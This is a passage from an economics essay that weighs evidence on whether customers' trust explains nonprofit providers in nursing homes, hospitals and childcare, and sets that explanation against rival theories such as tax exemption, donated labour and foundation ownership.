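Nonprofits give better care on average in both industries, but the advantage depends on the setting. It shrinks in English care homes whose residents pay higher fees, and it was hard to find in American states that regulated nurseries more strictly. Both patterns suggest that the profit motive harms care most where money is tight and rules are weak. That claim is broader than Hansmann's, since it does not require buyers to be ignorant of quality. The evidence from Minnesota comes closest to isolating hidden quality, because every nursing home there had to charge the same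 price for the same resident. Nonprofits scored 1% to 2% higher in the residents' survey and had about 14% fewer of the breaches that families were least likely to notice.

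## Do customers know or care who owns the provider?

A nonprofit's legal form attracts customers only if they know about it, expect better care because of it, and choose the provider for that reason. Researchers have tested all three conditions, and most of the results count against the theory.

### Can people tell which providers are nonprofit?

Most Americans do badly when asked who owns a hospital. Taylor, Franz and colleagues surveyed 2,569 adults online in November 2022 as a direct test of Hansmann's theory (*Public perceptions of US for-profit, nonprofit, and public hospitals*, 2023). They asked whether six famous hospitals were nonprofit, for-profit or public, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Among people who had heard of each hospital, 75% knew that St. Jude Children's Hospital, which is known for its fundraising appeals, was a nonprofit. Only 42% knew this about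 the Mayo Clinic and 34% about the Cleveland Clinic.

People did worse at identifying nonprofit hospitals near home. Only 24% correctly identified a local nonprofit hospital they knew. Of the local hospitals in the quiz, 61% were nonprofit, but respondents labelled 23% nonprofit and 43% for-profit. The survey's first page had defined the three ownership types and given the national share of each, so respondents had just read that most hospitals were nonprofit.

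Hansmann had already faced a similar finding. In Permut's telephone poll of New Haven households, a clear majority thought that Yale University was for-profit. Hansmann (1981), in *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise*, replied that Permut had asked the wrong people, because the theory needs only those who choose a provider to know its form. Yale's status matters mainly to its donors, few of whom would have answered a random telephone poll. Similarly, most people do not choose their own health insurer, because an employer does it for them.

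The evidence is mixed. Only 8% of the 119 childcare users in Jamie Newton's survey said they didn't know what type of provider they used, but Newton could not check whether the others were right. Elizabeth Mauser could, because she surveyed parents whose children all attended nonprofit centres. According to Malani and David, 56% of these parents correctly identified their centre as a nonprofit, and 14% said its nonprofit status had been important in choosing it.

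In the hospital survey, 87% of respondents had received care from at least one of the local hospitals they were quizzed about. People from households that had used, worked at or donated to a hospital were not significantly better at identifying its ownership form. This is most surprising for donors, since Hansmann's theory is supposed to fit them best.

Hansmann also argued in his defence that people who cannot choose their provider have no reason to learn whether it is nonprofit. About three-quarters of the respondents lived in an area with at least two types of hospital, but an insurer, a doctor or an ambulance crew may still have chosen for them. A lack of choice would explain the patients' ignorance, but it would also mean that their trust cannot explain why nonprofit hospitals do well.

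### What people expect from a nonprofit

Many people say they trust nonprofits more, but how many depends heavily on the question. In a New Haven survey, 42% of respondents thought a nonprofit would treat them more fairly and honestly than a for-profit, 12% did not, and 44% did not know or said "not necessarily". When asked whether they would care if a nursing home was labelled nonprofit, 28% said they would and 55% said they would not. Hansmann thought these answers were consistent with the market, since only about 15% of nursing home residents lived in nonprofit homes. He expected the label to matter when homes looked alike in price and service, or when customers did not trust their own judgement.

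Malani and David list several later surveys. In Mauser's survey, 25% of parents trusted nonprofits more than for-profits. In a 1995 survey of people choosing a health plan, 46% did. A 1996 poll found that as many people trusted nonprofits as distrusted them.

The most awkward results for contract failure theory come from surveys about hospitals from 1985 to 2000, which Mark Schlesinger, Shannon Mitchell and Bradford Gray reviewed. Roughly two-thirds of respondents saw nonprofit hospitals as more trustworthy, but a majority thought for-profit hospitals gave better care. Someone who holds both beliefs could sensibly choose the for-profit. A third of respondents could not coherently define nonprofit ownership. In *Restoring Public Legitimacy to the Nonprofit Sector* (2004), Schlesinger, Mitchell and Gray blamed this limited understanding for the declining legitimacy of American nonprofits.

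Taylor and colleagues found almost no difference in trust between types of hospital in 2022. On a four-point scale, nonprofit hospitals averaged 2.91, public ones 2.85 and for-profit ones 2.83. The earlier surveys asked different questions, so these results don't prove that opinion has changed.

Only 29% of respondents said that ownership had ever been relevant to where they sought care. Of these, 54% preferred public hospitals, 30% nonprofits and 17% for-profits. Taylor and colleagues count this against the theory, but public hospitals, like nonprofits, have no shareholders, so more than four-fifths of this group preferred a hospital that could not pay its profits to owners.

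Ownership also mattered most to people who were least confident of understanding medical information. Of those who always needed help with it, 75% said ownership had been relevant, compared with 18% of those who never needed help. Hansmann would predict this pattern, although only 87 people always needed help, and some of them may have ticked "yes" carelessly.

People respond to legal form when someone tells them about it. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) describes an experiment in which three consumer psychologists asked people to donate to an organisation that supported literacy and education. People gave 40% less when they believed it was a for-profit with a social mission than when they believed it was a nonprofit. According to Associations Now (2017), the researchers think people take profit as a sign of greed in an organisation with a prominent social mission, but may take it as a sign of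 competence in one without. The result supports the theory for donors, but its implications for nursing homes are less clear, because some families may see a nursing home as a charity and others as a business.

### Parents who think their centre is good

Contract failure also depends on whether parents can judge quality themselves. Ellman cited Newton's survey as evidence that they can, but Hansmann, using preliminary results, reported that 55% of those with an opinion thought quality was difficult to judge.

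In *Can consumers detect lemons?*, Mocan (2006) tested parents' judgement with data from the four-state study *Cost, Quality, and Child Outcomes*. Trained observers spent a day in each centre and scored its classrooms from 1 to 7 on items such as meals, naps and how staff talked to the children. Parents scored their own children's classrooms on the same items. The observers' average was 4.29 and the parents' was 5.46.

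Part of this gap arose because parents marked generously, adding a point or more to most scores, but they still tended to give better classrooms higher marks. They were much worse at using clues to judge quality. Mocan identified 14 features of centres and classrooms that were related to quality in the aspects of care that are hard to see. Parents with more than a high school education interpreted four of these correctly and two the wrong way round, and ignored the other eight. Parents who dropped in unannounced overrated their centre by more than other parents did.

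Parents did not treat for-profit status as a sign of good or bad quality. Yet after adjusting for centres' other features, Mocan found that for-profit centres in California and North Carolina were worse than nonprofits. Mocan also found limited evidence that nonprofit centres with spotless reception areas gave worse care where parents could not see it, which is the behaviour Hansmann expected from for-profit firms.

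Parents in this study have trouble judging quality. But most think their centre is good, so they have little reason to pay extra for a guarantee.

### What nonprofits tell their customers

If nonprofit status attracted customers, we would expect nonprofits to advertise it. In the early 2000s, Malani and David checked the websites and yellow pages listings of more than 2,800 hospitals, nursing homes and childcare centres. The table shows how often nonprofits stated their status and, for comparison, how often religious nonprofits stated their religious affiliation.

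| Where the provider could state it | Stated nonprofit status | Stated religious affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pages, hospitals | 2.5% | 100% |
| Yellow pages, nursing homes | 7.2% | 26% |
| Yellow pages, childcare centres | 2.8% | 56% |
| Home page, hospitals | 18% | 70% |
| Home page, nursing homes | 26% | 62% |
| Anywhere on website, hospitals | 61% | 72% |
| Anywhere on website, nursing homes | 65% | 86% |

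In each of the three industries, fewer than 7.5% of nonprofits mentioned their nonprofit status in the yellow pages. Malani and David report that 25% of nonprofits overall mentioned it on their home pages, and more than 35% did not mention it anywhere on their websites. By contrast, 77% of accredited childcare centres mentioned their accreditation in the yellow pages.

Cost cannot explain this, because a five-line listing cost $70 to $140 a month in the four cities that Malani and David priced, and adding a few words to a website costs almost nothing. They also interviewed the marketing directors of three hospitals. All three said they would include nonprofit status in advertisements because customers liked it, but none knew whether their current yellow pages listings mentioned it.

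Customers may value nonprofit status even if providers don't mention it on their websites. Only 32% of academic hospitals mentioned their academic status on theirs, though some patients presumably value it. Nonprofits may also publicize their status through television, newspapers or conversation, which Malani and David did not study. They also suggest that some patients may see nonprofit status as a sign of inefficiency, which would give nonprofits less reason to advertise it. But if the status puts off as many customers as it attracts, it gives nonprofits no competitive advantage.

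Malani and David also describe two studies of nursing homes. Tomas Philipson found no significant difference in price between nonprofit and for-profit homes, although regulation affects those prices so much that the result means little. Shin-Yi Chou found that nonprofits gave better care than for-profits only to residents who had no family to watch over them. These residents had the most to gain from a nonprofit home, yet they did not appear to seek one out.

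### Misplaced trust in Wisconsin

Weisbrod and Schlesinger (1981), in *Proprietary, Nonprofit, and Governmental Organization Behavior in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, concluded that people trusted nonprofits more than the nonprofits deserved. They studied Wisconsin's 601 nursing homes in 1976. They used breaches of state regulations to measure how far a home fell short of what it had promised, and complaints to the state to measure distrust. They reasoned that a family that trusts the managers will raise a problem with them or wait for them to fix it, while a family that doesn't will go to the authorities.

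For-profit homes averaged 170 breaches each, compared with 163 for secular nonprofits and 144 for church-run homes. The for-profit average was highest largely because for-profits ran most of the intermediate-care homes, the type with the most breaches. When Weisbrod and Schlesinger adjusted for the type of home, its size, its location and its prices, secular nonprofits had about 31 more breaches than for-profits. Church-run homes did not differ significantly from for-profits.

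Complaints followed the opposite pattern. For-profit homes averaged 0.52 complaints, secular nonprofits 0.25 and church-run homes 0.19. Secular nonprofits still had significantly fewer complaints than for-profit homes after the adjustments, even when Weisbrod and Schlesinger counted only complaints that officials had upheld.

Residents may have complained less because secular nonprofits were kinder in ways that regulations don't cover, so contented families overlooked breaches that would have angered them elsewhere. Counting only upheld complaints doesn't rule this out, because a contented family complains less about everything. Later studies have also tended to find fewer breaches in nonprofit homes. The Wisconsin results are still some of the best evidence that legal form affects how customers behave. But these customers had already moved in, so the results don't show that trust affected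 which home they chose.

### What if customers never notice?

Customers might not need to know who owns a provider if the professionals who refer them do. The only evidence here comes from the 318 people in the hospital survey who worked in health care. Ownership had been relevant to 61% of them when seeking care, compared with 25% of other respondents. Yet they scored about four percentage points lower than the others on the famous hospitals and not significantly higher on the local ones. The group included receptionists and administrators, so doctors who make referrals may know more. Even if they do, the argument applies less to childcare, which parents usually choose themselves.

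Customers might also infer from a religious name that a provider is nonprofit. For hospitals they would almost always be right, since only two of the 757 religious hospitals in the American Hospital Association's data were for-profit. Religious hospitals were also about ten percentage points less likely than other nonprofit hospitals to state their nonprofit status on their websites, as we would expect if the name already conveyed it. There was no such difference among nursing homes. Most nonprofits in both industries are secular, however, and a family that chooses a religious provider may care more about its religious affiliation than about what happens to the profits.

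A stronger reply is that the ban on paying out profit restrains managers whether or not customers know about it. None of these surveys counts against that, and it could explain why nonprofit homes give better care on average.

But accepting this reply means giving up the original explanation of how nonprofits compete. In the earlier example based on Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the selfish founder with a modest surplus narrowly preferred the nonprofit form, but only because buyers recognised it and paid $1,080 more. If buyers cannot tell the forms apart and pay every home the for-profit price, her payoff from a nonprofit falls from $3,100 to $2,240 and she chooses the for-profit form. A nonprofit in that market has to pay for better care without charging more for it. Since it gains nothing from customers valuing the ban, it can survive only with some other support, such as tax exemption,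 gifts, capital it already owns or a founder who wants something other than money.

Customers could still reward the results of the ban without knowing about it. If a home treats its residents well, relatives may notice and recommend it, as the high ratings of nonprofit homes in Maryland suggest. Those recommendations would help the home compete against worse ones, but only on the kinds of quality that relatives can see. A for-profit home that treated its residents equally well could earn the same recommendations.

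## How ratings, regulation and reputation erode the advantage

If families choose nonprofit homes because they cannot judge care for themselves, a reliable public rating should give them less reason to choose one. The theory of contract failure therefore predicts that nonprofits will lose market share when buyers become better informed. Explanations based on tax exemption or gifts do not predict this, because a rating changes neither.

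The earlier example of homes posing as nonprofits suggests that these impostors should be the first to give up the nonprofit label. Suppose the government publishes ratings in the case where a third of nonprofits were impostors. An impostor can then overcharge only the families who don't read the ratings. Once a third of families do, posing as a nonprofit is no more profitable than operating openly as a for-profit, even if all the other families trust nonprofits completely.

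Honest nonprofits keep their advantage for longer. In that example, good care cost $250,000 extra and families would pay $300,000 extra for it, but a for-profit home can charge more only to families who have read its rating. It profits from good care only if more than five-sixths of families have read the rating. Above that share, the founder of a for-profit home can provide good care and still take a profit in cash.

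### Nursing homes after better public information

In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Jones, Propper and Smith tested the prediction on American nursing homes. They used an increase in public information about quality that the homes had not caused, so it could not simply reflect changes already under way in the industry. The nonprofit share of homes then fell because some nonprofits closed and others changed their legal form. The lowest-quality nonprofits were the most likely to leave.

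The fall supports the theory of contract failure. Nonprofit homes give better care on average, so accurate ratings alone ought to have helped them against for-profits. They lost ground instead, which suggests that families had been relying on nonprofit status for reassurance about things they could now check in the ratings. The fall is also one of the few signs that legal form ever influenced which home people chose, since most people do badly when asked who owns a provider.

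But if the worst nonprofits lost most from better information, some of them had probably been benefiting from a label they did not deserve. They may have been for-profits in disguise or just badly run, and their departure is consistent with either explanation. A third explanation, less favourable to the theory, is that they lacked capital. Bad ratings put pressure on any low-quality home to improve, but a nonprofit cannot sell shares to pay for more nurses. Low-quality nonprofits might therefore have closed more often than low-quality for-profits even if no family had ever cared about the label.

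The argument also assumes that ratings reflect real differences in quality. Cornell, Grabowski and colleagues tested this in *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* with a version of the distance method, using changes over time in how far patients lived from nursing facilities with different star ratings. Patients who went to higher-rated facilities were less likely to die and returned to hospital less often.

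### When ratings cover only part of the care

A rating can improve the care it measures while worsening the care it leaves out. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu studied what happened when the US government began publishing comparable scores for nursing homes in April 2002. Inspectors already checked about 190 aspects of each home, but families found the results too long and too hard to compare. The new scores covered a short list of health measures, such as the share of residents confined to bed. Families noticed them, and visits to the government's web pages on nursing home quality increased tenfold.

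The scheme started in six states and went nationwide that November, so Lu could use homes in the other states as a comparison group. The sample covered 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. In both groups, some visits took place before the scheme began and some after.

Homes in the six states improved on some of the published measures. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, for example, fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%. But inspectors found 1.2 more breaches of regulations per visit. Almost all the extra breaches concerned residents' quality of life and the running of the home, which the scores did not cover. Unpublished aspects of medical care did not get worse, perhaps because the work that improves the published scores improves them too.

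Lu had reasoned that if the ban on paying out profit weakens incentives, nonprofits should have reacted less than for-profits. Their responses did not differ significantly on any measure, though nonprofits still had fewer breaches overall.

The ban on distributing profit weakens one motive for neglecting hidden quality, but a rating creates another. An aide with half an hour to spare can help a resident to the toilet or sit with her while she eats. Helping her to the toilet may improve the home's score, but no score covers company at lunch. A manager who wants full beds will have the aide help with the toilet, whether or not anyone can take home the profit. Lu points out that moving staff time towards the published measures could still be a good use of it if those measures matter most to health.

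Lu's preferred explanation is a model by the economist Joseph Newhouse, in which nonprofit managers try to provide as much care, of as high a quality, as they can without losing money. If families respond to scores, a home that wants more residents has to improve its scores. The model also predicts that nonprofits would fill more beds, and the days of care they provided did rise, but not by a statistically significant amount. Lu found no sign that nonprofits were copying nearby for-profits, since having more for-profits within ten miles made no difference.

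The results for donations fit Hansmann's theory poorly. Nonprofits that relied more on gifts did worse on the unpublished measures after the scheme began. For each extra percentage point of revenue from gifts, inspectors found about 0.39 more breaches. Lu suspects that these homes used good scores to attract small donors, who could not check anything else. This evidence is thin because only about half of the nonprofits reported their gifts.

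Lu also found no rise in for-profits' market share after the scores appeared, which seems to conflict with the fall in the nonprofit share that Jones, Propper and Smith found. Timing may explain the difference, because Lu's main sample ends about five months after the scheme began, and a home may need longer than that to close or change its legal form.

### Charity in place of a track record

A seller with a long record of satisfied customers should also need a label less. Evidence comes from eBay, where sellers can pledge 10% to 100% of a sale to charity. A nonprofit partner collects the money, so buyers know that the seller will pay.

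Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, found 22,610 sets of listings in which one seller offered apparently the same item at the same starting price but with different donations. About a third of the listings sold. Linking a listing to charity raised its chance of selling by 10.1 percentage points on average, and the highest bid by about 4%. For the quarter of sellers with the least feedback from earlier customers, the gains were 38.5 points and about 17%. The most experienced quarter gained less than a fourth as much.

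Buyers who enjoy giving to charity could explain the average gain, but they should be as willing to give through an experienced seller as through a new one. The gap between new and experienced sellers remained when the researchers allowed the effect of charity to differ between types of product and between charities. Buyers also had some reason for their trust, since sellers who linked all their listings to charity had about 40% fewer unresolved disputes than those who rarely did.

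The pledge remains a fairly reliable signal because a swindler who cares nothing for charity would earn more without it. Elfenbein and colleagues estimate that a seller who always pledged 10% would earn about 94% of what she could earn without donating, or 96% if she had little feedback. They could not rule out that a newcomer might accept the loss to build up good feedback faster.

These sellers are not nonprofits, since a seller who gives away 10% of a sale keeps the rest. The study therefore tests whether giving up money signals good character, not whether a ban on profit changes behaviour. But the pattern matches Vlassopoulos's model, in which a founder who can build a reputation does not need to give up her profit.

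### What can stand in for nonprofit status

Minimum standards protect everyone, including a resident who has no family and has never seen a rating. But Vlassopoulos notes that a licence sets only a minimum for what goes into a service and does not directly control its quality. A regulator can require three aides on every night shift, but it can't as easily require them to be patient with a confused man who rings his bell ten times. Inspectors also have to find the breaches. And because every legal home meets the minimum on paper, a licence does not help a founder prove that hers is much better.

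Certification can prove a home's quality if an outside body examines homes and publishes a grade or awards a seal. It works only for quality that the certifier can measure and compare, and Lu's results suggest that unmeasured quality may get worse. Adding more measures only partly solves this, because families had already found the full inspection reports too long to use. Anyone who audits an AI developer's safety practices will also have to choose what to measure. Families must trust the certifier as well, which is harder if the homes pay for their own certificates.

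Reputation can cover things that no inspector measures, such as whether the staff are kind. It doesn't depend on the same family buying twice, because families talk, and a chain of homes can bring its reputation to a town where nobody has used it before. But reputation works only if people find out about bad care soon enough for the loss of business to hurt.

Quality is hard to judge from a track record when failures are rare. In the earlier example, a nursing home saves $100,000 a year by dropping a night aide. Suppose that a fully staffed home has one serious night-time accident a year for every 400 residents, and a short-staffed home has one for every 200. A home with 50 residents would then have an accident about every eight years if fully staffed and every four years if short-staffed, so the short-staffed home would save about $400,000 on average before its first accident. About 54%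 of fully staffed homes would go five years without an accident, but so would 29% of short-staffed ones. A family that initially thought the two equally likely should conclude from a clean five-year record that the home has about a 65% chance of being fully staffed.

In *Nonprofit Status and Relational Sanctions*, the nonprofit form has an advantage because honest homes can also lose customers after accidents that were nobody's fault.

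A guarantee can remove the need for information, as happened in banking. Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, reports that mutual savings banks, which have no shareholders, held 87.5% of American time deposits in 1880 but only 31.5% in 1925, after ordinary banks became safer. He argues that deposit insurance then removed the mutual banks' remaining natural advantage, because savers no longer had to worry about how a bank invested their money.

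### Where the advantage lasts

Nonprofit status is most likely to keep its value where an important part of quality stays unmeasured and failures are rare or come to light late. If someone can measure the quality, a rating or a rule can replace nonprofit status as a sign of it. If failures are frequent and customers notice them quickly, a for-profit can build a reputation instead. Preventing bedsores is unlikely to give nonprofits a lasting advantage, because nurses can count bedsores and they develop quickly. A lasting advantage is more likely in schooling, since some faults in teaching appear only as the child grows up, after the parents have stopped paying fees.

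The same conditions also weaken the ban, which deters a manager from cutting quality only if she has some other reason not to. Where failures are almost never discovered, she has little reason to fear a scandal, so unless the cuts take effort or upset her staff, only her conscience can stop her.

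## Other explanations of where nonprofits survive

Most customers do not know which providers are nonprofit, so buyers' trust is unlikely to be the only reason nonprofits survive. Economists and lawyers have proposed several other explanations, which differ on where nonprofits should become more or less common.

### Tax exemption

Suppose a for-profit hospital owns buildings worth $200 million and makes a profit of $4 million a year after paying a 1% property tax on them. The property tax is $2 million, owed even in a year without profit, and a 25% tax on the profit takes another $1 million. A nonprofit rival exempt from both taxes can have running costs $3 million higher and still have as much left over. If tax exemptions are why nonprofits survive, they should be most common where taxes are high and the business needs expensive buildings.

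The evidence supports the first of these predictions. Hansmann reported in 1987 that nonprofits tended to have a larger market share in American states with higher taxes. *The Effect of Tax Exemption on the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals* (Gulley and Santerre, 1993) used several years of data and found that higher state corporate income taxes and higher local property taxes both increased nonprofits' share.

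Hwang and Lund give tax a smaller role, because not every nonprofit is exempt and many large companies pay little income tax. That is a fair point about income tax, but a hospital cannot avoid local property tax by moving its buildings elsewhere.

The tax exemption might explain why nonprofit garages are so rare. To grant it, the federal tax authority requires a distinct charitable purpose, which an ordinary garage would struggle to show. But legislators may have exempted hospitals and schools because they were already charities, in which case the exemption cannot explain why nonprofits arose in those fields and not in others.

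Contract failure theory also allows taxes to matter, since an exemption could sway an undecided founder. The two theories differ more over what would happen without the exemption. Fitness centres are a useful case because customers can judge a gym fairly easily. Harrison and Seim, in *Nonprofit Tax Exemptions, For-Profit Competition and Spillovers to Community Services*, estimate that ending the exemption would reduce the entry of nonprofit fitness centres by 26% and leave for-profit entry unchanged. Most of the lost centres would also have run youth programmes. These figures come from a model of the industry, not from an actual repeal. If they are right, about three-quarters of nonprofit gyms would open without the tax advantage, and contract failure can hardly explain those gyms either.

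Bolton and Mehran (2006) argue that where nonprofit and for-profit firms compete directly, exemption from income tax can weaken the competitive pressure on nonprofits. When it does, a large nonprofit market share is poor evidence that buyers value nonprofit status.

### Unmet demand for public goods

Burton Weisbrod, who co-wrote the Wisconsin nursing home study, argued that nonprofits supply public goods when the government provides too little for some citizens. Suppose a town has three equal groups of voters, who want it to spend $0, $20 and $100 per resident on clearing footpaths. A majority vote should settle on $20, because two of the groups would oppose any increase and two would oppose any cut. Those who wanted $100 can then pay for more work through a charity.

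Nonprofits should therefore be more common where citizens disagree about what the government ought to provide, and less common where the government spends more. Neither prediction depends on how well buyers can judge quality. Ghatak and Mueller cite figures that offer some support. In eight countries, health, education and social services made up 61% of nonprofits' contribution to national income. But quality is also hard to judge in those services, so the pattern fits Hansmann's theory equally well.

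Weisbrod's argument explains why some people want more than the government provides, but not why they give their money to a nonprofit instead of a company. Hansmann's account of donors explains that choice, since a company's owners could keep the gift. Lester Salamon, a scholar of the nonprofit sector, argued against Hansmann that if people only wanted a provider they could trust, we would expect them to rely more on government agencies than on nonprofits. One possible answer, based on Weisbrod's argument, is that outvoted citizens turn to nonprofits because they want more than the government provides.

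The two theories therefore work best together, and mainly for donative nonprofits. Weisbrod and a colleague also applied the idea of demand for public goods to hospitals, but a hip operation mostly benefits the patient who has it. The idea explains a hospital's research better than it explains ordinary treatments.

### Managers who value output or quality

In Newhouse's model, which Lu applied to nursing home ratings, managers value care for its own sake. If treating one more patient brings in $9,000 and costs $10,000, an owner who cares only about profit turns the patient away. A manager who values the treatment itself at $1,500 accepts the patient and covers the loss from elsewhere in the budget. Cho and Zhu found evidence of this motive in nonprofit nursing homes in California.

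A founder with these preferences could still choose a for-profit company and accept lower profits. Lakdawalla and Philipson, in *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, therefore treat the founder's preferences and choice of legal form as separate questions. They predict that nonprofits' share of an industry rises with the number of firms and with how much firms' costs fall with experience, and falls as public subsidies pay for more of the demand. One likely reason, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, is that a founder gives up little by accepting the ban on distributing profits when competition leaves little profit to take.

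The prediction about subsidies fits nursing homes, where Medicaid pays for many residents and most homes are for-profit. It fits hospitals poorly, because nonprofits dominate even though public programmes pay for much of the care.

When families got better information about the quality of American nursing homes, the nonprofit share fell, as contract failure theory predicts. If nonprofit managers chose high quality for its own sake, the information should have helped nonprofits, because families could then see which homes were good.

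### Hospitals run for their doctors

The economists Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch argued in 1973 that doctors effectively control nonprofit hospitals and run them for their own benefit. American patients have traditionally paid the hospital and the doctor separately. If a patient will pay $30,000 in all for an operation that costs the hospital $18,000, a for-profit hospital that charges $22,000 leaves $8,000 for the surgeon. A nonprofit that charges only its costs leaves $12,000, so the surgeon earns $4,000 more even though the nonprofit pays out no profit.

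Doctors have this influence because they decide where patients go. Hwang and Lund cite the law professor Evelyn Brody, who pointed out that patients cannot check themselves into a nonprofit hospital they trust, because a doctor with the right to admit patients there has to send them.

The theory also explains why most dental practices are for-profit. Hwang and Lund count this as evidence against Hansmann in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A dentist can own the practice and take the profit directly, but a surgeon needs a large building shared with many colleagues, and an outside owner would want a return.

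Hospital conversions also fit the theory, since Glaeser and Shleifer traced them to doctors' interests. The theory is weaker where hospitals pay doctors fixed salaries, because a salaried surgeon does not receive the surplus that the hospital doesn't take. It explains little about childcare, where no comparable profession decides which centre a family uses.

### Donated labour

Shaviro thought that underpaid staff would not want to enrich an owner. The economist Patrick Francois gave a less obvious reason why committed people may work for less at a nonprofit, and Ghatak and Mueller restate his reason in a model.

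Suppose a research assistant and her manager both want a project to succeed. The necessary effort costs the assistant the equivalent of $10,000 (all figures here are invented), and she values success at $8,000. If she shirks, the manager can rescue the project himself at a cost of $22,000.

In a for-profit firm, success brings the manager $20,000 in profit and another $5,000 in personal satisfaction, so he would rescue the project. Because the assistant knows that it will succeed without her, she will work only if the job pays her at least $10,000 more than she could expect after being fired.

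In a nonprofit, the manager has to take the profit as perquisites worth 80 cents on the dollar. Success is then worth only $21,000 to him, so he would let the project fail. The outcome now depends on the assistant's effort, and $2,000 of extra pay is enough to make her work. The manager saves $8,000 in pay and loses at most $4,000 from the ban on distributing profit, so he prefers the nonprofit form.

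The assistant is worse off, however, because she does the same work for $8,000 less. A for-profit firm that had to compete for her could offer more, so Ghatak and Mueller think nonprofits depend on a surplus of motivated workers. The nonprofit's manager also will not step in if her work goes wrong.

The theory does not depend on what customers know about quality. The importance of volunteers gives it some support. According to Ghatak and Mueller, volunteer time accounted for about a quarter of nonprofits' contribution to national income, on average, in seven countries. But volunteers may also choose nonprofits because they trust them not to misuse free labour, an explanation closer to contract failure. The model cannot show which reason matters more because, by design, it excludes differences in the quality customers receive.

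### Purpose in place of shareholders

Hwang and Lund mainly ask how an organisation without shareholders avoids being badly run. According to their theory of "purposeful enterprise", a purpose that staff believe in can replace much of the monitoring that shareholders would otherwise do.

A purpose guides managers when goals conflict. Most American states require a nonprofit to name a charitable purpose, and its directors have a duty to pursue it. Hwang and Lund's example is the clothing company Patagonia, an enterprise foundation that aims to protect the planet. It has expanded its repair and second-hand business, knowing this would reduce sales of new clothes. Hwang and Lund argue that an instruction to maximise shareholder value would not have settled the decision, because growth would have raised revenue but might have damaged the brand.

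A purpose can also motivate staff to work harder and accept lower pay. OpenAI's purpose helped it recruit some of its early researchers from better-paid jobs. Hwang and Lund also cite a study by Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, which covered nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms and found better accounting and stock market results at firms with a clear purpose. These firms have shareholders, so the study supports having a purpose but does not test the nonprofit form. Hwang and Lund accept that for-profit firms can also benefit from a purpose, but think the ban on distributing profit makes it easier for nonprofits to convince staff that the purpose is genuine.

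Finally, staff and donors can hold managers to an organization's purpose. In 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 730 of the 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board reinstated him within days. Hwang and Lund see the employees' threat as an effort to protect the mission from a misguided board.

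The OpenAI case is weak evidence for that view. The board was the body legally responsible for the mission, and many employees probably had money at stake, because OpenAI's structure allowed them to receive equity. Hwang and Lund admit that outside pressure can pull an organisation away from its purpose. In 2019 the University of Alabama returned $21.5 million to its largest donor, who had apparently tried to influence hiring at the law school.

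Hwang and Lund add that nonprofits save money by not paying dividends and that nobody can take them over against the board's wishes. They expect ordinary nonprofits to do best in low-margin work with modest capital needs, such as schools, hospitals and generic drugs, and enterprise foundations to suit profitable businesses with long, costly research. Contrary to Hansmann, they also expect this kind of control to suit some makers of standard goods, because competition keeps managers efficient and some customers will pay more to support a cause.

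Their theory is hard to test because most of the examples are successes, and almost any successful organisation can point to a purpose. But they also mention a group of savings associations, seventeen of which became foundation-owned companies after 1988. Only six survived to 2009, perhaps because staff did not identify with a purpose, though that explanation would fit any failure. The theory needs a measure of purpose that is independent of the organisation's success, much as Hansmann's answer about garages needed a separate measure of contract failure.

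### How foundation-owned companies perform

Hansmann has largely accepted that contract failure does not explain foundation-owned companies such as Carlsberg, IKEA and Mahle, which are Hwang and Lund's main evidence against his theory. In Denmark, foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations. Hansmann and Thomsen wrote in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) that buyers of beer, container shipping and hearing aids did not seem unusually short of information. Founders might therefore have given these companies to foundations for reasons that had little to do with reassuring customers.

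Hansmann and Thomsen kept part of the theory by treating the founder as a donor. A brewer who wants his company to outlive him cannot check what his successors do after his death. If he leaves it to a foundation, the directors have less reason to ignore his wishes because they cannot profit from doing so. They describe this as "an ongoing gift from his live self to his dead self". Before 1987, Danish law also spared the gift from inheritance and capital gains tax. Neither reason explains how the companies perform afterwards, since they pay the same taxes as their competitors.

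Most of the evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies perform well. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen 1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Thomsen and co-authors later found that such companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. German foundation-owned firms, however, have done slightly worse financially than similar firms.

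*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compares listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies earned an average of 12.1% on their assets, compared with 10.0% for other firms. Adjusting for size, age, industry and other differences widened the gap to between 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Founders probably hand over healthy companies more often than failing ones, which would produce such a gap even if foundations added nothing. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had kept their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could have foreseen profits so far ahead. But weak companies may have disappeared over those decades, leaving the strong ones in the sample. Several foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's, paid for the research.

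One of their results favours Hansmann's explanation. The foundation-owned firms' advantage was larger in the life sciences, mostly among makers of drugs and medical equipment, whose quality is hard to judge. The result also fits Hwang and Lund's view that foundations suit drug companies because research takes so long.

Hansmann and Thomsen's own data on 113 Danish companies raise a problem for the purpose theory. Companies did better when the foundation kept some distance from them, measured partly by separate boards, separate offices and outside shareholders. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this distance leads directors to judge a company by its profits, as an outside owner would. Purpose may still help, because directors who want money for charity have a reason to seek profit. But in Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation the foundation imitates shareholders' monitoring, whereas Hwang and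 Lund say purpose replaces it. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points more on their assets than listed ones, although Hansmann and Thomsen had expected a stock market listing to help.

### Telling the theories apart

The table shows how nonprofits' share of an industry should change under each theory. Some entries extend a theory's reasoning beyond the predictions its authors made.

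| Theory | Buyers become better informed | Taxes on for-profits rise | The business becomes more profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract failure | Falls | Rises somewhat | Falls, because founders give up more cash |
| Tax exemption | No change | Rises strongly | Rises, because the exemption saves more |
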